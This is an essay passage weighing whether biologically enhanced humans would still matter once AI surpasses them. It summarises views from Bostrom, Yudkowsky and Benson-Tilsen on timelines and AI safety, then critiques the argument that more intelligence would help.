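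### Would enhanced people still matter?

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field, and expects biological enhancement to reach only relatively weak forms of it. In The Conversation article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he writes that the ultimate limits of machines far exceed those of any biological cortex, however much people enhance it. He nevertheless favoured enhancing people first because, although more intelligent people would build advanced AI sooner, they would also be better able to manage its arrival. Enhancing people first was easier to plan for in 2014, when AI researchers in a survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

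Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about machines and, partly for that reason, keener on enhancement. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the companion website to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could come close to physical limits that brains are far from reaching, and that a strong advantage in one or two respects might be decisive. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that Yudkowsky hopes much more intelligent people could work out how to make advanced AI safe. The plan depends on someone first delaying that AI for long enough.

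Benson-Tilsen agrees, arguing that people may get only one attempt at making AI safe, so they would have to understand the problem in advance instead of learning from failures, and that depends on good ideas. Benson-Tilsen also argues that there would be less reason to build dangerous AI if millions of very able people were already curing diseases. The shortest argument is that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help.

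That last argument is weak. Less able people might build dangerous AI more slowly, which could reduce the danger. The argument also leaves out whether enhanced people would arrive in time. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some enhanced people might work on building such AI, but replies that if a society uses its ablest people this way, it has a problem that takes more intelligence to solve. This may be true, but the extra intelligence doesn't help if it arrives after the AI.

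The timing also supports the harsher view that AI makes enhancement irrelevant. If machines can do research better and more cheaply than anyone by 2048, people with an extra 15 or even 50 IQ points would add little to what the machines discover. Enhanced people would have AI to help them, but so would everyone else, and the machines might do most of the work either way. Enhanced people could still help judge what the machines produce, if they can follow reasoning that others can't. How long they could keep up depends on how fast the machines improve.
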